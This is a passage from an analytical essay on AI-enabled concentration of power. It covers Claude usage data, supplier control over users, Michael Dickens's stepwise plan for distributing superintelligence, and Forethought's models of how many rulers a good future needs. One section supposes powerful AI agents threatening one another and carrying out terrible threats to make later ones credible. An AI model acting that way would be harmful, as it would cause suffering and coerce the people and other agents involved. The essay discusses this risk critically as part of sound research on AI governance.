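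In February 2026, the 20 countries that used Anthropic's model Claude most per person accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent in earlier data, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). Over the same period, use became more equal among American states. India uses Claude more than any country but one, yet it ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). About 45 per cent of the tasks there involve software, which suggests that many users belong to India's large technology workforce.

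Across all countries, computing and mathematical tasks made up 35 per cent of conversations in Claude's consumer app. Personal uses rose from 35 to 42 per cent between November and February as more casual users joined. Claude attracts many programmers, so these shares probably don't apply to AI in general.

Equal access might not lead to equal results either. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, or 3 to 4 points when Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks. They may have learned from practice, or people who got little from Claude may have stopped using it. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. If better-paid work benefits more from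 extra computing, giving everyone the same amount would help some people much more than others.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 regular users, who weren't representative of the public. Users outside high-income countries estimated that AI could already do more of their work than users in high-income countries did, by about 10 percentage points. People in poorer countries may therefore be easier to replace with AI, even though they have less of it.

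### Use without control

Altman and Pachocki compare the spread of AI to electricity reaching rural America in the 1920s. An electricity company can cut off a customer but can't make the customer's radio favour the company, whereas an AI company can both withdraw its system and change what it tells people. Digital Trends' *Mark Zuckerberg wants AI superintelligence in everyone’s hands* points out that Meta's users wouldn't control the infrastructure, safeguards or limits behind their agents. Daly compares such an agent to a terminal connected to the king's computer.

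Anthropic has already shown that it has both kinds of control, by shutting off its best models in June and by briefly adopting a policy that could silently worsen some users' answers.

How much this matters depends on what people use AI for. A woman who learns accounting from a chatbot keeps the knowledge if the company closes her account. If she is using the chatbot to organise a campaign against that company, or against a government that can give the company orders, she may lose access when she most needs it. A billion people with agents from one supplier can do many different things in ordinary life, but in a conflict with the supplier they may have little more independence than subsidiaries of one company.

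Users are less exposed if they can switch to another supplier or to a downloadable model, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta is publishing the weights of a new downloadable model, Muse Glimmer. But switching suppliers doesn't protect users if one government can give orders to all the main ones, and a model on a home computer will usually be weaker than the suppliers' models. Zuckerberg also promises to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for new models. But they may find it hard to overrule him because, as he acknowledges, Meta is founder-controlled.

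### Dickens's step-by-step plan

A developer that builds a superintelligence might simply decide to keep it. In August 2026 the blogger Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketched a way to make that less attractive (ASI means artificial superintelligence):

1. Give everyone a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent.
2. Build a new generation that is only slightly better, so that it couldn't defeat all the older assistants combined.
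3. Give everyone the new generation, then repeat the last two steps.

A developer that kept a new generation for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world, which it would lose.

This illustration, which is not Dickens's own, shows what this requires. Suppose an AI's strength is its computing power multiplied by how effective the model is. If a defector has a share c of the world's computing power and everyone else uses a proportion r of theirs to resist, the defector's model must be r(1 − c)/c times as effective as their older one to match them.

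| Defector's share of computing | If others resist with all their capacity | With half of it | With 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times | 50 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 19 times | 9.5 times | 0.95 times |
| 14% | 6 times | 3 times | 0.3 times |

A defector with 1 per cent of the computing power needs a model about 99 times as effective as everyone else's if the others use all of their computing power to resist, but only about 5 times as effective if they use a twentieth of it. If each generation of models is twice as effective as the one before, the defector would have to develop seven generations in secret in the first case and three in the second. If the required multiple is below 1, the defector would win even without a better model.

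The bottom row uses the average share of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing. They rent much of it to customers, but a company prepared to fight the rest of the world might take it back. It could also switch off any assistants running on its servers. So small steps are a weak safeguard if computing remains this concentrated.

The safeguard also depends on a shared norm. Hospitals and businesses would want to keep using their AI for their own work, and one person's resistance would make almost no difference. Like the officers in Singh's account of coups, people might join whichever side they expected to win. They would probably resist in large numbers only if they already saw withholding a new generation of AI as an attack on everyone and expected others to see it the same way. They would also have to find out about it, which is difficult while a developer uses the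 new generation only internally.

The multiplication is crude because a stronger model may solve problems that no number of weaker ones can. Dickens gives his plan only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of getting round the problem of developers keeping the best AI, and he would much prefer an international treaty to pause frontier development. He points out that his plan would also need an international agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the rules.

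This is a strong objection to treating the plan as an easier alternative to a pause. Countries might be more willing to sign a treaty that allowed steady improvements, but inspectors would have to measure the size of each step as well as check that nobody took a forbidden one. AI companies haven't yet agreed on how to measure the size of a step.

### What equal strength would not prevent

Even if everyone received an equally strong AI assistant, some people could use theirs to do terrible damage. If one person in ten million wanted to kill on a mass scale, a world of eight billion would contain 800 such people. Everyone else could outvote or outfight them, but that wouldn't stop a disease one of them had already released. Dickens doubts that gradual distribution helps with this. An early response to OpenAI's founding, published by the Future of Life Institute, compared OpenAI's aim to sending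 every household instructions for a cheap nuclear bomb so that no country could monopolise the weapon.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new medicines, and change his approach if cases of harm appeared. Controlling materials makes sense, but if he waits for a case of harm, the first one could kill millions of people. His argument is stronger for software, where fixes are easy to copy, though Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

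Strong agents might also fight each other. Zuckerberg wants competing agents to check one another, but Dickens worries that they could cause tremendous suffering through war, revenge or threats. One agent might threaten something terrible to get its way, then carry it out to make its next threat believable. Suppose each pair of agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious conflict in a given year. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is about 4 per cent, while a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, which raises the chance to over 99 per cent. Most personal assistants would be too weak to do much harm in a fight, so the calculation applies mainly to agents with large resources of their own. Among those agents, norms about which threats are unacceptable could matter more than keeping their strength equal.

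Finally, Dickens points out that a balance of power protects only those who take part in it. Most sentient beings alive today are animals, and he sees no realistic prospect of every factory-farmed chicken having a superintelligent assistant. Digital minds that can suffer might not have one either. The freedom people already have has done little to help factory-farmed chickens, and the treatment of both animals and digital minds would depend on what the people with assistants wanted.

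## One ruler's values or many in the long-run future

If humanity survives and settles other star systems, whoever holds power will choose what to build there, which minds to create and how to treat them. One person might make all those choices. That possibility isn't remote if the estimated 23 per cent chance of rule by fewer than 25 people is roughly right.

There are good reasons to oppose a single ruler even if he governs well, because his rule would be unfair to everyone else and coups tend to put ruthless people in charge. It is a separate question whether a future shaped by one person's values would also contain less of value, supposing that person avoided catastrophe.

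Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, so a society could get most things right and still miss most of the value. For example, it might cure every disease and end poverty but keep trillions of digital minds in servitude. People today may be making a similar mistake by slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year.

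### Would everyone come to agree?

If everybody who thought for long enough reached the correct moral view and acted on it, a single ruler could do as well as many people sharing power. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of early readers expected even a global dictator to work out what was best and do it.

This view has some support. People with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and freedom, and many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have moved in broadly the same direction for centuries. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. People who already had every luxury might also spend the rest of their wealth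 on others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still think convergence is unlikely. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them while disagreeing about what they are for. Someone who cares only about pleasure might eventually want to turn people into beings in constant bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who cares about satisfying desires would think a terrible loss. Disagreements like this could grow over time, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

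Some past agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after years of pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Other moral progress came from mistreated people who protested and went on strike, but chickens can't do this and a digital mind designed to enjoy servitude wouldn't.

Wealth does not reliably make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income.

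The philosophical part of the argument depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct view to strike most people as strange. People might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it, as some avoid lectures about charity. If there are no such truths, each person reasons from their own intuitions, and nothing leads them all to the same view. Even two people who came to believe that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind should have them.

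The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first. Moral truth might be close to common sense, in which case many people might follow it. But a dictator would still have to want to find it, since nobody could force him to look for it.

Someone who expects no convergence might conclude that they should seize power themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most people have too little power for this to achieve much. In their example, a person with a billionth of all power spends a lifetime increasing it a hundredfold. This raises the value of the future by only about a millionth of what that person could achieve with total power. They think the same person would do more good by assuming that convergence is possible and working to make the future safer or better for everyone. This is a good reply for nearly everybody, but it doesn't apply to the few people who might be able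 to take over and who most need a reason not to.

### The chance that somebody is right

If rulers' views don't converge, having many rulers makes it more likely that at least one holds the best view. If 1 person in 100 holds it, a ruler chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Among 100 rulers who reach their views independently, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, where the rare actor is harmful instead of good.

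But in both cases, people with the right values hold only 1 per cent of the power on average. Having many rulers therefore helps only if someone can do a lot of good with a small share.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a situation in which this is possible. Most rulers are "easygoers", who want a good life in our own galaxy and care little about distant ones. A few are "bodhisattvas", who hold the best view and devote most of their resources to it. A few others are "rivals", who want the distant galaxies for something incompatible. If the rulers auction space, the bodhisattvas and rivals can buy the distant galaxies cheaply, and the bodhisattvas' share determines how much of the possible value the future achieves.

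Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival.

| Number of rulers | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Average share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 50% |

Adding rulers can't raise the average above 50 per cent, because it adds as many rivals as bodhisattvas. The essay puts the true rate of bodhisattvas anywhere from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million, and so argues that extra rulers would probably help until there are roughly 100,000 to a million of them.

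Having more rulers also makes it more likely that one is a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything if they could. If 1 person in 100,000 is a destroyer, the chance of having at least one is about 10 per cent with 10,000 rulers and almost 100 per cent with a million. Based on the essay's guesses about how common destroyers are, the best number of rulers falls to about 10,000. But according to the essay, it is fairly unlikely that one person could do so much damage.

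Overall, the paper estimates that 10,000 to a million rulers would be best, but says the true number is probably higher because the calculation leaves out fairness and how rulers gain power. The inputs are guesses, so the exact range deserves little weight. The more useful result is that going from one ruler to 10,000 matters much more than going from a million to eight billion. On this measure, a coup by a small group is therefore worse than a gradual rise in inequality that leaves millions of people with power.

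The model also treats rulers as if they differed as much as people chosen at random. A hundred colleagues who seized power together would probably be much more alike, and might add few values beyond their leader's.

### What the rulers could gain by trading

Two people who disagree about morality can sometimes both get more of what they want by making a deal. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

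Suppose two rulers, A and B, have to divide two regions of space. A values region 1 at 10 and region 2 at 4, while B values region 1 at 4 and region 2 at 10.

- If they split both regions in half, each gets 5 + 2 = 7.
- If A takes all of region 1 and B takes all of region 2, each gets 10.
- If one of them rules alone, that ruler gets 14 and the other gets nothing.

Someone who thought A and B equally likely to be right would expect a value of 7 from a single ruler chosen at random, 7 from the even split, and 10 from the trade. So in this example a second ruler adds nothing on average unless the two can trade.

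How much they can gain depends on whether value rises in proportion to resources or levels off. A total utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, and twice as many galaxies can hold twice as many happy people. Someone who wants one flourishing civilisation may need only one galaxy and get almost nothing from a second. For four simple cases, the table shows how much each of two rulers would get of what they want.

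| What the rulers want | Even split | Best deal |
|---|---|---|
| Each needs only 1% of resources | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| One needs only 1%, and the other's value rises in proportion | 100% and 50% | 100% and 99% |
| Value rises in proportion for both, but their aims are incompatible | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Both want nearly everything, so that half is worth only a quarter | 25% and 25% | 50% each on average, by tossing a coin |

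The second case is the most hopeful, because a total utilitarian could take the distant galaxies and leave the Milky Way to people with more ordinary wishes. In the third, each side can gain only at the other's expense. Similar values can make this conflict worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship. Each could more easily make a deal with an environmentalist than with the other.

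In the fourth case, sharing satisfies nobody. A believer who thinks the future is good only if everyone everywhere shares the faith gains little from half the universe and would rather gamble on all of it. Ord suggests coin tosses for smaller disputes, such as which of two projects a pair of friends should work on for an afternoon. With the universe at stake, the loser of a toss would have a strong reason to break the agreement, because a war could give them another chance to win.

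Large groups have another way to gain, even when every member values twice the resources twice as much. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with copies of themselves, but also values a galaxy of happy civilisations a thousandth as much, whoever owns it. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of them, which they value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of copies. If only ten owners made the same agreement, each would end up with 1 per cent of the value they would get from copies. A very large group could therefore have a strong reason to switch, while a dictator would have little.

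But each owner would do even better if everybody else switched and they didn't. Governments solve this problem today by taxing people, so Forethought favours spreading power widely under a government that can still collect taxes. It doubts that social norms could replace taxes, because social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. The result also depends on which preferences people share, since a million people who all slightly enjoyed cruelty could make the same kind of agreement. And if people always spend a fixed share of their income on shared causes, as their behaviour today partly suggests, making those causes cheaper wouldn't lead them to spend more.

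MacAskill once thought that a future in which humanity survives would achieve, on average, less than 1 per cent of its possible value. The arguments about convergence and trade have raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns against thinking of such a future as bleak, since one that achieves even a tiny fraction of its possible value could be far better than the world today.

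### Whether rulers would learn from one another

This section has so far treated the rulers' values as fixed, but people who argue with equals may change their minds. A dictator's advisers depend on him, so they have reason to praise his values. In its essay on moral diversity, Forethought expects most of the benefit of honest criticism to come from moving from one ruler to between ten and a hundred. Having more rulers might help if a few of them defended rare views that included something everyone else had missed.

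*The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a similar argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society benefits when some people develop unusual moral views, because a few of those views may turn out to be real advances, even though most will be wrong. Early opposition to slavery is an example of such an advance.

A single ruler might be enough, if they were curious enough to ask AI systems to make the best case for every known moral view and invent millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between 1 person in 10 and 1 in 10,000 would do this, so a group of 10,000 rulers would probably include at least one, but the others would still have to listen. If each ruler retreated into a private world of friends and flattering AI systems, having thousands of rulers wouldn't improve anyone's views.

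### Threats, failed bargains and grasping values

A single ruler has nobody to bargain with, but also faces no threats from others. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. He has less to spend on what he values if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

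Even rare threats could do great damage if causing harm takes fewer resources than doing an equal amount of good. If a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would cancel the good done with the other 99 per cent. The danger is particularly serious if the value of good things levels off while the badness of suffering doesn't, because adding more happy people would then do little to make up for the suffering. People with good values may also refuse to make threats, and so lose resources to people who are willing to. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they haven't studied threats closely. Little public writing about threats exists, partly because researchers worry that explaining how they work could encourage people to make them.

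Bargains can also fail without any threats. Victoria has to trust that Paul is avoiding meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Ord thinks the second is harder to establish, because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay them to stop.

The record of such bargains so far is not encouraging. Before the 2012 American election, a website called Repledge planned to let Republican and Democratic donors cancel out their donations and send the money to charity instead. It closed before anyone could make a trade, probably because of uncertainty about election law. Far more capable AI could make bargains easier to find and contracts harder to break, but it couldn't create a deal between two people if no deal would serve both their aims. A majority might also ban something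 that a minority values enormously, even if allowing it would barely affect the majority.

Competition could eventually favour the wrong values even if everyone kept their bargains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries about "locusts", who care only about growing and gaining power. A group that wants galaxies for happy people must eventually stop expanding and use them for that, while locusts can burn everything to reach the next galaxy sooner. A group that starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows them 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else will hold more than half after about 230 years.

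Patience could favour better values, since people who want to help others far in the future have more reason to save. But patient people can also be selfish or wrong. One reader of Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts completely unrestrained would reduce the future's value by only about 20 per cent, though he thought people would need serious protections if attackers had the advantage in space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, but this frightens him because whoever imposes them could also stop people from learning or changing.

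### Shared values or shared law

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2009 blog post that people should worry less about whether future robots have the right values and more about whether humans and robots accept the same law. He suggested that someone who had to move abroad would look for a country with work, cheap goods, people they liked and protection from theft, rather than choose by how its people answered a survey about values. Once robots became far more capable than humans, the choice would be more like picking a country to retire to. Humans would have little to offer, but could live comfortably if the robots respected their property. Hanson was more hopeful that robots would do so if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

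His argument is strongest where people mainly want to be left alone, and weaker where the law leaves someone out. Many societies have protected property among citizens while treating slaves as property, and a law that kept perfect peace between rulers could still let each ruler create digital minds that suffered. Whether the law protected those minds would depend on the lawmakers' values. Retired people also usually live among voters who expect to retire one day, but robots would have no reason to expect to become human.

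Norms could help in three ways, and Hanson's argument supports only two of them. A norm could push everyone towards the same moral view. That might end some conflicts, but such pressure can spread a false view as easily as a true one, and it would remove the disagreement that makes having many rulers useful. The Mormon case shows how quickly outward agreement can become sincere.

A norm of keeping agreements is much more clearly useful, because rulers can keep a bargain without agreeing about what is good. Ord notes that a shopper who is given the wrong change would struggle to involve the police, so buying vegetables depends more on custom than on criminal law. He thinks similar customs might develop around moral trade if it became common enough. They would be especially useful when some rulers see little value in resources beyond a certain point while others see value rise in proportion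 to resources, since a deal can then give the second group much more without leaving anyone worse off. A ruler who wants nearly everything would still be tempted to break such a deal.

A norm against threats might be the most valuable of the three but would probably be the hardest to maintain. One ruler who ignored it could do enormous harm, and those who gained from extortion would have little reason to accept it. The norm would also have to distinguish extortion from a fair penalty for breaking a contract, since both involve saying that something bad will happen unless someone complies. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a legal system could prevent such threats while being both stable and acceptable to everyone.

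Enforcement is also a problem, because an authority strong enough to stop any ruler from carrying out a threat might be strong enough to rule alone. The rulers could limit this danger by giving the authority only a few tasks, such as enforcing contracts and punishing extortion, and by requiring many rulers to approve its use of force. But if too many had to approve, a few rulers who profited from threats could block the use of force against them.
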